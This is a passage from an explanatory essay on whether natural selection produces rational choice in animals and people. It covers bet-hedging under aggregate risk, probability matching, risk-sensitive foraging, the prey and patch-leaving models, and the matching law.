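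So the animals are coherent over lifetime strategies but incoherent over foods. Nobody can predict the thrush's choice between beetles and snails from a fixed ranking of foods, however many pairs they have tested. The thrush is also open to a money pump if its environment stops working as it did for its ancestors. An experimenter could give it a beetle and offer a snail in exchange with no berries in sight, then berries for the snail, then a beetle for the berries. If the thrush follows its usual rule, it accepts every trade and ends up with a beetle again, minus the energy it spent trading. If its ancestors had often faced such trades, selection would probably have produced a different rule.

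*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006) asks whether we should call behavior "irrational" if it achieves the individual's goal but breaks consistency rules. The word does seem wrong for these animals. But that judgment depends on knowing what the goal is and that the behavior achieves it, which is hard to establish for a real animal.

### Keeping the explanation testable

If an observer may redescribe the options freely, any behavior can be called coherent, so calling an animal coherent predicts nothing about what it will do. Even the bird that wastes energy by flying in circles would count, since it might value each patch differently depending on where it has just been. *Optimality Analyses of Operant Behavior* illustrates this objection with a man who eats Chinese food for lunch one day and American food the next. Saying that his tastes changed overnight explains nothing, because it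 would explain a sudden craving for dog food equally well. A fixed set of preferences in which the two cuisines are imperfect substitutes also accounts for his lunches, but it rules out dog food in all but desperate circumstances.

The Bristol models avoid this objection because they restrict which differences between options count. Berries matter only through their effect on the thrush's rate of gain, which can be calculated in advance. If berries yield r calories a minute, taking beetles gives (3 + 8r) / 9 and taking snails gives (6 + 8r) / 12. These are equal when r is 0.75, so the thrush should switch from snails to beetles if berries yield more than that and keep taking snails if they yield less. It should also not switch for berries that its ancestors never found in the same place twice. Neither prediction follows from the explanation that the bird likes beetles better near berries.

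The explanation risks becoming untestable when researchers infer the environment from the behavior it is meant to explain. Fawcett and colleagues call their method reverse engineering, in which they start with a bias and look for the least environmental complexity that would produce it. They acknowledge that finding one such explanation doesn't rule out others. *Irrational choice and the value of information* defends a similar practice of using failed predictions to build better models. This is reasonable as long as researchers then test the new model on new data. Otherwise a biologist could always find some past environment in which the behavior would have increased fitness, much as adaptationists can with human behavior.

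Measurements of natural environments would provide an independent check. In the simplest model, conditions switch between two states, and each state has a fixed probability of ending per unit of time. A state with a probability of 0.1 a day lasts 10 days on average. Conditions persist in the theory's sense if the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Field biologists could estimate these probabilities from how long bushes bear fruit or flowers hold nectar, without observing the animal's choices. Experimenters could also expose groups of animals to different patterns of change and test whether their biases differ as predicted. For biases that take generations to change, they could let fruit flies or nematode worms evolve under each pattern.

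The theory also predicts stronger biases in species that depend on patchy, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers with a stable supply. The evidence so far is suggestive at best. Experimenters have found contrast effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Bees fit the prediction well, but the list could also reflect shared ancestry or a tendency to publish only positive results. A proper test needs measurements of each species' food supply.

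*Foraging in a non-foraging task* tested a related prediction in people. Participants chose whether to gamble for points and needed a minimum number to "survive". The experimenters varied how rich the environment was. A player who maximizes the chance of survival should accept more gambles in a poor environment, whereas one who maximizes average points should not care how rich it is. The study concludes that fitness maximization explains how people's attitudes to risk changed. It calls the alternative utility maximization, which is misleading because a player with a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for failing would gamble just as a fitness maximizer would. The experiment is a good test of which quantity people maximize, because the experimenters set both the richness and the minimum.

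Inconsistent choices may also arise without giving any advantage in the wild. In BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, Trimmer says people used to assume that such behavior was not optimal, either because the species was not adapted to the task or because the solution took too much computation. In some cases they may have been right. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, nematode worms preferred one smell to another by about two to one. When the experimenters added a third smell, the preference reversed to about two to one the other way, although only about 10% of the worms chose the new smell. The study traces such inconsistencies to interactions within single sensory neurons. Those interactions could be a side effect of a nervous system that uses few resources, or selection could have kept them because the third smell signals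 something about food in the soil. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, allow for both kinds of explanation. For the worms, it would be useful to find out which foods occur together in the soil, and for how long.

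## Whether selection favors expected-utility choice under risk

The small bird choosing between thicket, hedge and field can still be an expected-utility maximizer, with its chance of survival as the expected utility, because each bird's risks are independent of the others'. But when a drought or a hard winter affects every bird at once, selection may eliminate the type that has the most offspring on average.

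### Independent and aggregate risk

Independent risk affects individuals separately, as when a hawk takes one bird and leaves the next, while aggregate risk affects a whole population at once. The economist Arthur Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out which attitude natural selection favors toward each kind of risk.

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, illustrates the difference between independent and shared risk with two ways of foraging. A safe forager always finds 5 units of food, while a risky one has an even chance of finding 9 or 1. Suppose each unit of food adds one offspring. If each risky forager's luck is independent, about half of a large population find 9 units and half find 1. They average 5 offspring each, the same as the safe foragers, so selection favors neither. But if the weather gives all risky foragers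 the same result each year, their numbers multiply by 9 in good years and by 1 in bad ones. Over one good year and one bad year they multiply by 9, while the safe foragers multiply by 25. The risky type's long-run growth factor is the geometric mean of 9 and 1, or 3 per year.

Variation that affects everyone therefore reduces long-run growth even if the average stays the same. The geneticist John Gillespie estimated the reduction as half the variance, which is accurate if the fluctuations are modest. A type that leaves 1.45 offspring in good years and 0.65 in equally common bad years averages 1.05, with a variance of 0.16. Its long-run growth is about 0.97, so it slowly dies out. If the same variation were independent across individuals, the reduction would be the variance divided by the population size, or 0.00016 in a population of 1,000.

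Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives a criterion that covers both kinds of risk. Selection favors the type with the highest value of

Σₛ πₛ · ln( Σₖ qₖₛ · ψ(xₖ) ),

where πₛ is the probability of environment s, qₖₛ is the probability that an individual of this type gets outcome xₖ in that environment, and ψ(xₖ) is the expected number of offspring from that outcome. The inner sum averages over independent risks, and the logarithm and outer sum deal with the aggregate ones.

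With only one possible environment, the logarithm doesn't change the ranking, so selection favors the type with the most expected offspring. This is expected-utility choice with ψ as the utility function. Such an animal may still be cautious about food if a second helping adds fewer offspring than the first. When all risk is aggregate, selection also favors expected-utility choice, but with the logarithm of offspring as utility. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn 2003) offers a proof that logarithmic utility beats every other preference in selection. Okasha points out that this holds only when all risk is aggregate, whereas most real animals face a mix of aggregate and individual risk.

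### Betting on the weather

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, apply this reasoning to a choice between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. In a simple numerical example, one action yields two offspring in a sunny year and none in a rainy one, and the other does the reverse. The probability of sun is 0.75, and all individuals share the same weather. Individuals of the same type inherit the same fixed probability of choosing the action that succeeds in sunny years.

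| Probability of betting on sun | Average offspring | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 75% | 1.25 | +14% |
| 90% | 1.40 | +4% |
| 95% | 1.45 | −9% |
| 100% | 1.50 | Dies out in the first rainy year |

A type that always bets on sun has the highest average number of offspring but only a 6% chance of lasting ten generations. The 75/25 mix leaves 1.5 offspring per individual in sunny years and 0.5 in rainy ones, so its long-run growth factor is 1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25, or about 1.14 per generation. In general, if p is the probability of sun and f the probability of betting on it, long-run growth is highest when f equals p. If the weather varied independently for each individual instead, the type that always bets on sun would grow by 50% a generation and the mix by only 25%.

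The best mix of strategies doesn't always match the probabilities of the conditions they suit. Robson recounts Theodore Bergstrom's model of squirrels that store nuts. Gathering is dangerous, and only half of the squirrels that try to gather enough for a long winter survive the fall. Three quarters survive if they gather only enough for a short winter, but they starve in a long one. If one winter in ten is long, a type that always stores for a short winter eventually dies out. The fastest-growing type stores for a long winter with a probability of 30%. Its geometric mean yearly survival is 58%, compared with 50% for a type that always stores for a long winter.

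### Whether mixing is irrational

An individual that bets on rain has an expected 0.5 offspring, and one that bets on sun has an expected 1.5. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan, who studied such mixtures in 1982, called them "coin-flipping altruism", because some individuals seem to sacrifice themselves for the lineage.

Grafen disagrees, because he counts offspring relative to the population average. If 75% of the population bet on sun and 25% on rain, individuals leave 1.5 offspring on average in a sunny year. A sun-bettor's two offspring are then 1.33 times the average, and since 75% of years are sunny, its expected relative success is 1. In a rainy year the average is 0.5, so a rain-bettor's two offspring are 4 times the average. Since 25% of years are rainy, its expected relative success is also 1, so neither bet is a sacrifice. If 90% of the population bet on sun, a rain-bettor's expected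 relative success would be 2.5, so a sun-bettor who switched would gain.

Mixing maximizes the genotype's long-run growth, and no other choice would be better for the individual, so it is not irrational for either. Mixing is a mistake only for someone who wants the largest expected number of offspring or who is betting money on independent events.

Biologists call this kind of spreading "bet-hedging." Grafen thinks the term is misleading when applied to an individual's decisions. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. One mother divides her effort equally between offspring suited to wet years and offspring suited to dry years. Another flips a coin and puts all her effort into one kind. The second mother's number of surviving offspring varies far more, but if the population divides its effort equally between the two kinds, both mothers have the same expected relative success.

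### When the two kinds of risk combine

Okasha recounts an example of Robson's in which selection favors a choice that looks worse for the individual. In the first gamble, a single event decides whether everyone leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1, with equal chances. In the second, each individual independently has an equal chance of leaving 8.5 offspring or 1. Anyone who cares only about their own number of offspring should take the first gamble, since it offers the same odds and the same bad outcome but a better good one. But in the long run, a type that always takes the first gamble grows by a factor of 3 per generation, while a type that always takes the second grows by a factor of 4.75. No utility function that values 9 offspring above 8.5 can reproduce the choice selection favors.

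Philip Curry showed that expected utility can be restored if utility depends on an individual's offspring relative to the population average. As Grafen states, types that mix the options must be able to arise for this to work. If everyone takes the second gamble, the average is always 4.75. An individual that takes the first expects 5 offspring, or 1.05 times the average, so it should prefer the first. But the fastest-growing type takes the first gamble only about 7.5% of the time, and in a population with that mix, both gambles give an expected relative success of exactly 1.

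It is doubtful that real organisms could have such a utility function. Okasha notes that selection has made people care about their relatives, which brings individual preference closer to what selection favors. But caring about how many offspring one has relative to others would require tracking everyone else's broods, which is probably impossible for most organisms. He therefore finds it plausible that selection produces creatures that violate expected-utility theory, though he leaves open whether this explains the violations economists observe.

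The size of the effect depends on how aggregate risk affects the population. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) distinguish environmental variations, which change birth and death rates, from natural disasters, which cut the population instantly. In their continuous-time model, environmental variations lead to expected-utility choice, with the same attitude to independent and aggregate risk. Only disasters make aggregate risk worse than independent risk. Growth rates add up over time, so a population that grows continuously at 4% a year for half the time and 2% for the rest grows at 3% on average. A disaster instead multiplies the population by the fraction that survives. Brennan and Lo's rainy year is a disaster in this sense, so their result may apply less well to animals whose bad years only slow reproduction.

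### Why people match probabilities

Brennan and Lo offer their model to explain probability matching. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a person wins by guessing tosses correctly. Always guessing heads is right 70% of the time. Most people guess heads on about 70% of tosses, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

It is unclear how far other animals engage in probability matching. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, list ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates among the species that do. But Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, cite experiments in which rats, monkeys, pigeons and fish tended to settle on the better option.

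Brennan and Lo's model predicts matching only if the payoff from the wrong choice is low enough relative to the payoff from the right one. Let p be the probability of the usual condition. Let r₁ be the payoff from the usually better action divided by the payoff from the other action when the usual condition holds, and r₂ the same ratio when it doesn't. Always choosing the usually better action is best if p/r₁ + (1 − p)/r₂ is at most 1. With a 70% chance of the usual condition, a payoff of 2 for the right choice and 1 for the wrong one gives 0.7/2 + 0.3/0.5 = 0.95, so mixing the two actions doesn't help. If the wrong choice has a payoff of 0, the model predicts matching.

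Lo and colleagues tested this prediction with 82 volunteers, who guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear next. One picture appeared 70% of the time. A correct guess earned two virtual dollars, worth 5 cents each. A wrong guess earned nothing for some participants and one virtual dollar for others. The analysis included only the 75 who had paid attention and excluded their first 50 guesses. As predicted, participants who earned nothing for a wrong guess chose the more common picture less often (p = 0.022, one-sided), but neither group chose the two pictures in exactly the predicted proportions.

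The first group mixed more, although a mistake cost them twice as much and simple incentives should have made them mix less. But the model applies only if the payoffs in the game represent offspring. Brennan and Lo say that reproductive success depends on total wealth. Adding a few cents to anyone's wealth leaves both ratios close to 1, so the model predicts no mixing. Participants also faced independent risks, so they would have had to bring a habit that evolved under aggregate risk into a game where it costs them money.

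Feher da Silva and Baldo instead propose that people match because they look for patterns. They simulated animals with small neural networks, which evolved for 1,000 generations to predict a repeating string of 0s and 1s. Two thirds of the digits were 1s, and strings ranged from 3 to 729 digits. Networks that could learn their string predicted nearly every digit. Those whose strings were too long always guessed 1 and were right about two thirds of the time.

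The researchers then shuffled the digits to remove the pattern. Networks that had learned a string still guessed 1 about two thirds of the time and were right only about 56% of the time. The less capable networks kept guessing 1 and were right about 67% of the time. So the networks matched because they were too good at finding patterns, not because they had too little memory. Pattern-finding raises accuracy by 33 percentage points when there is a pattern and lowers it by 11 when there isn't, so it raises average accuracy if more than a quarter of sequences contain a learnable pattern.

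Lo and colleagues' experiment fits the pattern-seeking explanation well. Forty-four percent of participants reported seeing a pattern in the random pictures, and they mixed their guesses more than the others did. The difference between the payoff groups appeared only among people who said they had used a strategy. About half of the participants also made guesses that correlated with their own earlier ones, whereas an inherited coin flip would make guesses independent. Pattern-seeking can explain the payoff difference too. Perfect prediction would add 0.6 virtual dollars per guess for those who earned nothing when wrong and 0.3 for the others, so the first group had more reason to look for patterns.

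The simulation is a crude model of people, because each network learned a single string and none evolved to recognize randomness. But on present evidence, pattern-seeking is the better explanation of human probability matching. Brennan and Lo show that selection can produce mixing, but they don't show that this is why people mix.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Selection might also have changed how people treat probabilities. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, begin with herders in the dry north of Kenya. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, but households prefer a mixture and shift toward camels once they are wealthy enough. A household with a mixed herd of mostly camels has a nearly 70% chance of surviving long-term, compared with 0.4% for a household with only goats. Household survival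 multiplies from year to year, so many good years can't make up for one that nearly destroys the household.

In Price and Jones's model, an organism has value functions that translate consumption into things such as fertility and survival in the short term. These functions can't reflect how conditions vary over time, and pessimistic probability weighting corrects for this. The model uses rank-dependent expected utility, which economists developed to describe human choices. It ranks outcomes from best to worst and calculates, for each one, the probability θ of doing at least as well. A function w transforms θ, and each outcome's weight is its w(θ) minus that of the next better outcome. A pessimist has w(θ) at or below θ, which gives less weight to good outcomes.

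Suppose w(θ) is θ². In an even gamble between 9 and 1 offspring, the 9 gets a weight of 0.25 and the 1 gets 0.75, so the gamble is worth 3, which equals its long-run growth if the risk is aggregate. But the same rule values an even gamble between 8 and 2 at 3.5, while its long-run growth is 4, so no single curve suits every gamble. Price and Jones accept that the best degree of pessimism depends on the risks an organism faces, and claim only that some pessimism is always best.

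Pessimism can also produce the Allais paradox. In the usual version, people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected-utility theory rules out this combination, because removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair. Both preferences follow if w(θ) = θ² and utility is 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. The certain million is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.990, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

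Someone with these preferences violates the independence axiom but still has complete and transitive preferences. Rats seem to be similar. According to Robson, they choose transitively between pairs of gambles but still show Allais-type violations. This hints that the violations originated before humans, though not necessarily in the way Price and Jones propose. Pessimism explains only part of how people treat probabilities. In an early experiment, people bidding for lottery-like gambles were optimistic about small chances, overweighting winning chances of up to about 10%.

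### Hunger and risk-taking

The best-known test of risk-taking in animals concerns a single animal's survival. Suppose a bird needs a certain amount of food by nightfall, and can choose between a steady 12 seeds and an even chance of 6 or 18. If it needs 10 seeds, it should take the steady option, which guarantees survival. If it needs 15, it should gamble, because 12 seeds would leave it to starve and the gamble gives it a 50% chance of surviving. Under the more general energy-budget rule, an animal should avoid variation in food when the expected amount covers its needs, and seek it when the expected amount falls short. This switch is consistent with expected utility because the bird maximizes its chance of survival in both cases.

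In a 1980 study, Thomas Caraco and colleagues gave yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice between a fixed number of seeds and a varying number with the same average. The birds preferred the fixed number when their expected intake covered their energy needs and the varying number when it didn't. In a later experiment, cooling the birds, which makes them use more energy, also shifted their preference toward the varying number.

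Other species have mostly not followed the rule, and when Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the research in 2013, they found little support for it. This may be partly because few animals are close enough to starvation for the rule to apply. A junco can die on a cold night if it is a few seeds short, but an animal with a week's reserves has no reason to gamble over one afternoon's food. This makes the rule harder to test, because an experimenter who finds no switch can always say that the animals weren't hungry enough.

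Kacelnik and Juan Reboreda developed an alternative explanation based on how animals remember quantities. It uses Weber's law, under which errors in perception grow in proportion to the quantity perceived. In Robson's simplified example, an animal chooses between a guaranteed reward of 2 and an even chance of 0 or 4. It remembers the 2 as anything from 1 to 3, the 4 as anything from 2 to 6, and the 0 exactly. It recalls one value for each option and picks the larger. It chooses the guaranteed reward about 53% of the time, because the recalled 2 always beats a 0 and occasionally beats a 4. If the numbers are delays, the animal prefers the smaller value, so the same errors make it choose the variable option about 53% of the time.

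The theory thus predicts that animals avoid variation in amounts and seek it in delays, without assuming that they need to reach a target. It also predicts that hungry and well-fed animals make the same choices, so it can't explain why Caraco's juncos switched.

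## How closely foraging animals match optimal models

The energy-budget rule depends on how close an animal is to starving, which is hard to measure. Most research on foraging has tested simpler models, which use the long-run average rate of energy gain as a proxy for fitness. *Foraging Theory* (Stephens 1990) reviews the two models that biologists have tested most. One predicts which prey an animal should take, and the other predicts how long it should stay in one place.

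### Which prey to take

Suppose a bird searches for two kinds of grub. A large grub yields 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to handle, and the bird finds one for every 20 seconds it spends searching. If it eats only large grubs, it gains 10 units every 25 seconds, or 0.4 a second. A small grub yields 1.5 units and also takes 5 seconds to handle. The bird should ignore small grubs, because it would gain 2 units on average in those 5 seconds if it kept looking for large ones.

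If the bird has to search for 50 seconds to find each large grub, eating only large grubs yields 10 units every 55 seconds, or 0.18 a second. Five seconds of searching is then worth 0.9 units, so the bird should also eat any small grub it finds. It should start eating small grubs once large ones take more than about 28 seconds to find.

However common small grubs are, the bird should ignore all of them when large grubs are less than 28 seconds apart, and take every one otherwise. Biologists call this all-or-nothing prediction the zero-one rule. It assumes that the bird knows how much each kind of grub yields and how often it will find one, and that it recognizes each grub immediately.

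*Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)* (Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues, 1977) reports a test of the model on five captive great tits, which are small songbirds. A moving belt carried two kinds of prey past each bird, one more profitable than the other. When both kinds were scarce, the birds took both. When the profitable kind came past more often, they ignored the other kind, no matter how much of it there was. Both results match the model, except that the birds did not switch in a single step. Krebs and colleagues suggest that the birds spent time sampling the prey to find out how common and profitable each kind was.

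Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the test with the prey in random order, so that a bird could not predict what would come next. The birds took the more profitable prey in 95% of cases. When the more profitable prey was rarer than the model's threshold, their response to the poorer prey did not differ significantly from always attacking it in 77% of cases. Above the threshold, it did differ in 67% of cases. But the birds never dropped the poorer prey completely, and Cressman, Krivan and colleagues (2014) note that most foragers are partly selective.

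Most explanations for these partial preferences concern what the animal knows. *A mechanistic model for partial preferences* (2000) simulates predators that know the density of prey only within the range of their senses. Because prey numbers vary from place to place, the predators' acceptance of poor prey declines gradually as good prey becomes more common. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, treat detecting camouflaged prey as a problem of telling a signal from noise, for which the best policy is often to attack with some intermediate probability. When they changed the proportions of the prey, great tits adjusted in the predicted direction but too slowly. The birds' behavior suited average conditions over several hours, including part of the previous day.

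Partial preferences also reduce intake only slightly near the threshold. If the bird in the example finds a large grub every 30 seconds and a small one every 5, it gains 0.292 units a second by taking both kinds and 0.286 by taking only large ones. A bird that mixes the two policies loses at most 2%, and selection against so small a loss would be weak.

The model does worse outside the laboratory. Sih and Christensen reviewed the research in 2001 and concluded that the model explains at least the basic diet choices of many predators, but perhaps not of those that hunt mobile prey. A likely reason is that mobile prey can escape, so a predator may eat mostly slow animals even if it would prefer fast ones.

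### When to leave a patch

The second model applies to food that comes in patches, such as berries on a bush, and that runs down as the animal eats. Suppose that after t seconds in a patch a bird has gained Gt/(t + k) units, where G is all the food in the patch and k is the time it takes to get half of it. If the bird needs T seconds to travel to the next patch, its average rate of gain is

Gt / ((t + k)(t + T)) = G / (t + k + T + kT/t).

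The rate is highest when t + kT/t is lowest, which happens when t is the square root of kT. If k is 10 seconds and travel takes 40 seconds, the bird should stay for 20 seconds. If travel takes 160 seconds, it should stay for 40, so quadrupling the travel time doubles the best length of stay.

Eric Charnov published the general result, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. Under this theorem, an animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there has fallen to its average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time. With G at 60 and travel at 40 seconds, both rates are 0.67 units a second after a 20-second stay. Stephens emphasizes that the best stay meets this condition whether or not the animal applies it as a rule.

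The biologist Geoff Parker applied the idea to mating in yellow dung flies. Females come to fresh cattle dung to lay eggs, and males seize them as they arrive. The longer a male copulates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less than the last. The female is therefore like a patch, and the time the male spends finding and guarding a female is like travel time. The theorem predicted a copulation of 42 minutes, and the flies averaged about 36 (Simmons, Parker and Hosken 2020, *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*).

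The 6-minute gap probably matters very little. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, describe the fraction of eggs a male fertilizes as 1 − e^(−ct), where t is the length of copulation and c is the rate at which he replaces other males' sperm. The product ct is about 2.2 for males of all sizes, because small males transfer sperm more slowly but copulate for longer. If a male copulates for 36 minutes, with a ct of 2.2, and his best time is 42 minutes, he must spend about two and a half hours searching and guarding per female. Stopping 6 minutes early then lowers his long-run rate of fertilization by less than 1%. An animal can therefore clearly miss the predicted time and still be very close to its maximum fitness.

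Dung flies are unusual in leaving early. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed 26 studies that allowed a comparison between how long animals stayed in a patch and how long the theorem predicted they would stay. Only three matched the prediction. The animals mostly stayed too long in 19 studies, mostly left too soon in two, and made both errors about equally in the other two. Bluegill sunfish that moved between four equal patches in a pond stayed between 4% and 157% too long on average, depending on how much prey there was. In one laboratory experiment with varying travel times, however, 11 of 12 starlings stayed exactly as long as the theorem predicted.

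Animals may overstay partly because leaving too soon lowers their rate of gain more than staying too long by the same amount. In the example with 40 seconds of travel, leaving 10 seconds too soon lowers a bird's rate by 10%, while staying 10 seconds too long lowers it by 3.6%. An animal that can't time its stay precisely should therefore aim to stay slightly longer than the theorem's optimum. This doesn't explain the worst cases, since staying 157% too long in the same example would lower the rate by about 18%.

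Nonacs thinks the theorem leaves out something important, because random mistakes would not nearly all go in the same direction. He simulated a forager that can starve, meets predators and reproduces according to how well it feeds. In the basic version, a predator hides in some patches. The chance of meeting it falls from 10% in the forager's first period in a patch to 1.4% in the eleventh, since a patch that has been safe so far is probably safe. Each move to a new patch carries a separate 5% risk of death. The best strategy depends on the forager's energy reserves, but consistently involves staying longer than the theorem predicts.

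Nonacs's explanation fits some of the details. Blue jays that searched empty patches for too long did so even more after the experimenters had fed them, so they probably weren't staying because they thought food was scarce elsewhere. A well-fed bird has less reason to risk moving. But Nonacs knew that animals overstay before he built the model, so the pattern can't count as a successful prediction. To test the model, researchers would need to vary the danger of moving, or compare animals whose predators lie in wait with animals whose predators hunt actively.

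### The overall record

Stephens and John Krebs compiled 125 tests of the two models in a 1986 book and found only 11 unambiguous quantitative matches. About 64% of the studies weren't designed to test quantitative predictions, which leaves about 45 that were. Even if all 11 matches came from those 45, only a quarter of them succeeded. The models did much better at predicting the direction of an effect:

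| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Animals prefer prey that yields more energy per second of handling | Supported in over 75% of relevant studies |
| They stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer | Supported almost everywhere researchers have looked |
| Whether they take a kind of prey doesn't depend on how common it is | Mixed |
| They always take a given kind of prey or always ignore it | Consistently rejected |
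| They stay in a patch for the length of time that maximizes their rate of gain | Rarely exact, and most animals stay too long |

The psychologist Russell Gray dismissed the first result as trivial because animals obviously prefer better food. The ecologist Thomas Schoener replied that this was not obvious to ecologists before foraging theory, who mainly argued about whether animals were selective at all. Schoener is right about the history, but Gray's objection matters for the question of maximization, because an animal that only tended to prefer more food in less time would pass this test too.

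Stephens notes that the two successful predictions are the ones theorists would expect to hold even if the models' details changed. The effect of travel time, for example, should appear under any model in which animals maximize their rate of gain. He used to argue strongly for rate maximization, but gave it up partly because it implies that animals should not care how variable their food is, and juncos and other animals do care. He concludes that foragers act economically, in the sense that they tend to choose more food in less time.

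Okasha and Paternotte base their claim that most organisms are close to optimal on the success of optimality research. Foraging studies support this claim well on the direction of behavior but only weakly on its exact amount. The dung fly results show that the exact amount may be the wrong thing to measure. A better measure would be how much fitness each animal loses by deviating from the optimum, but few of these studies estimated it.

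### Matching and maximizing

Psychologists who study choice in the laboratory have found a different regularity, the matching law, under which an animal's share of choices for each option equals the share of its total reward that came from that option. A pigeon that has had three quarters of its food from the left key pecks that key three quarters of the time. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, point out that this is the same as getting an equal average reward per choice from every option the animal uses. The matching law is different from probability matching, which people show when they guess coin tosses.

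If the reward for each option is fixed, an animal can equalize its returns only by sticking to one option, and the matching law then allows the same behavior as maximizing. Matching and maximizing can lead to different behavior when present choices change later rewards. In Sakai and Fukai's example, option A gives a reward of 1 if the previous choice was B and nothing if it was A. Option B gives 0.2 after A and 0.4 after B. An animal that ignores its past choices and picks A with some fixed probability gets the most reward, an average of 0.45 per choice, by picking A 25% of the time.

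But at that point A yields 0.75 per choice and B only 0.35, so A looks better. An animal that shifts toward whichever option is yielding more will choose A more often, which lowers the yield of both. It stops shifting when it picks A 75% of the time. Both options then yield 0.25 per choice, so neither looks better, although the animal is getting little more than half the reward it could. This is matching, and Sakai and Fukai prove that it results whenever a learner tries to maximize its reward but ignores how its choices affect future rewards.

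An animal that took account of its last choice could alternate between A and B and earn 0.6. The same learning method can find this pattern if the animal keeps track of the right facts about its past. So matching can result from a good learning method combined with too little memory, and isn't necessarily evidence that the animal has a goal other than maximizing reward.

Matching also seems to suit animals that must decide quickly. Kubanek (2024), in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, simulated 9,000 situations with between 2 and 10 options, in which more effort brought more reward, usually with diminishing returns. An animal that tried each option once and then divided its effort by matching got 90% of the maximum possible reward on average. An animal that searched for the maximum needed at least 16 evaluations of its options to do as well. The figure of 16 depends on the search method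 Kubanek chose. His simulations also left out cases where effort spent on one option reduces the payoff from another, as happens in Sakai and Fukai's example.

Houston and colleagues use the debate about matching and maximizing to illustrate ecological rationality, since several rules may perform about equally well in the wild but very differently in a laboratory.

### Giving up food for useless information

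In some laboratory choices, animals give up much more food than they do by matching. In experiments by Thomas Zentall and colleagues, pigeons preferred an option that gave food 20% of the time to one that gave food 50% of the time. With the poorer option, a signal showed at once whether food was coming, but the pigeons could do nothing with this information and had to wait the same time either way.

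*Irrational choice and the value of information* reports similar experiments with starlings. A bird pecked one of two lit keys, and 10 seconds later it either got food or didn't. After it chose the informative key, one color showed that food was certain and another that there would be none. After it chose the uninformative key, the colors didn't show whether food was coming. The six starlings chose the informative key 99.9% of the time, so they got 60% less food than they could have. They kept choosing it when the experimenters cut its chance of food to 15% and then to 10%. At 5% they still chose it about three quarters of the time, and they abandoned it only when it gave no food.

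The birds understood the signals. When they could choose directly between the colors, they chose the color that meant food over the uncertain colors in more than 80% of trials, and they almost always chose the uncertain colors over the one that meant no food.

The article's explanation is that a wild predator gives up a chase once it is certain that the prey will escape. Starlings in nature therefore never have to wait for food they know is not coming, and the way they value options ignores such waiting. They also ignore the time between one choice and the next, which is the same for both options. This leaves 10 seconds of waiting per reward for the informative key and 20 for the uninformative one, where half of the waits end without food. On this account, starlings should prefer the informative key however rarely it gives food.

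A second experiment tested this idea. One group of starlings got the informative signal only at the end of the 10 seconds, so they were uncertain for equally long with either key. These birds almost always chose the key that gave more food. Another group got no signal when food was coming but still saw the color that meant no food. If the preference came from the thrill of seeing a rare good signal, it should have disappeared in this group. These birds at first chose the richer key, but eventually chose the informative one about 98% of the time.

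The article also claims that the starlings' preference would maximize their food if they could act on the information. This is true only if the next opportunity comes quickly. There were 25 seconds between trials, so a starling that could walk away from hopeless waits would get 0.2 rewards every 27 seconds from the informative key, compared with 0.5 every 35 seconds from the other. The informative key would be better only if the gaps were shorter than about 3 seconds. The comparison with a chase therefore explains why starlings might ignore hopeless waits, but not why they ignore the time between opportunities. To explain that, the article relies on a theory of learning in which animals value a signal relative to its surroundings, so any delay common to all options cancels out. Starlings may learn this way, but this is a limitation of their minds, and the article doesn't show that it increases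 their fitness in the wild.

### Whether an optimality model can fail

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticized this pattern of explanation in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). They complain that biologists divide an organism into separate traits and invent an adaptive story for each one. If a trait turns out not to be optimal, biologists explain this as a compromise with some other demand, and so treat the imperfection as a product of adaptation too. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to pay more attention to how an organism's development and ancestry limit what can evolve. Gould later wrote in *The Pattern of Life's History* that they were attacking the idea that natural selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself.

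Foraging research gives critics many examples of explanations added when animals depart from an optimal model. Researchers explain that great tits take poor prey to sample it, and that animals stay too long in a patch to avoid predators. When gibbons did not leave fruit trees at the rate of gain that the marginal value theorem requires, one suggestion was that the pairs were patrolling their territories. Critics in the 1980s were blunt, and Pierce and Ollason (1987) titled their paper *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*.

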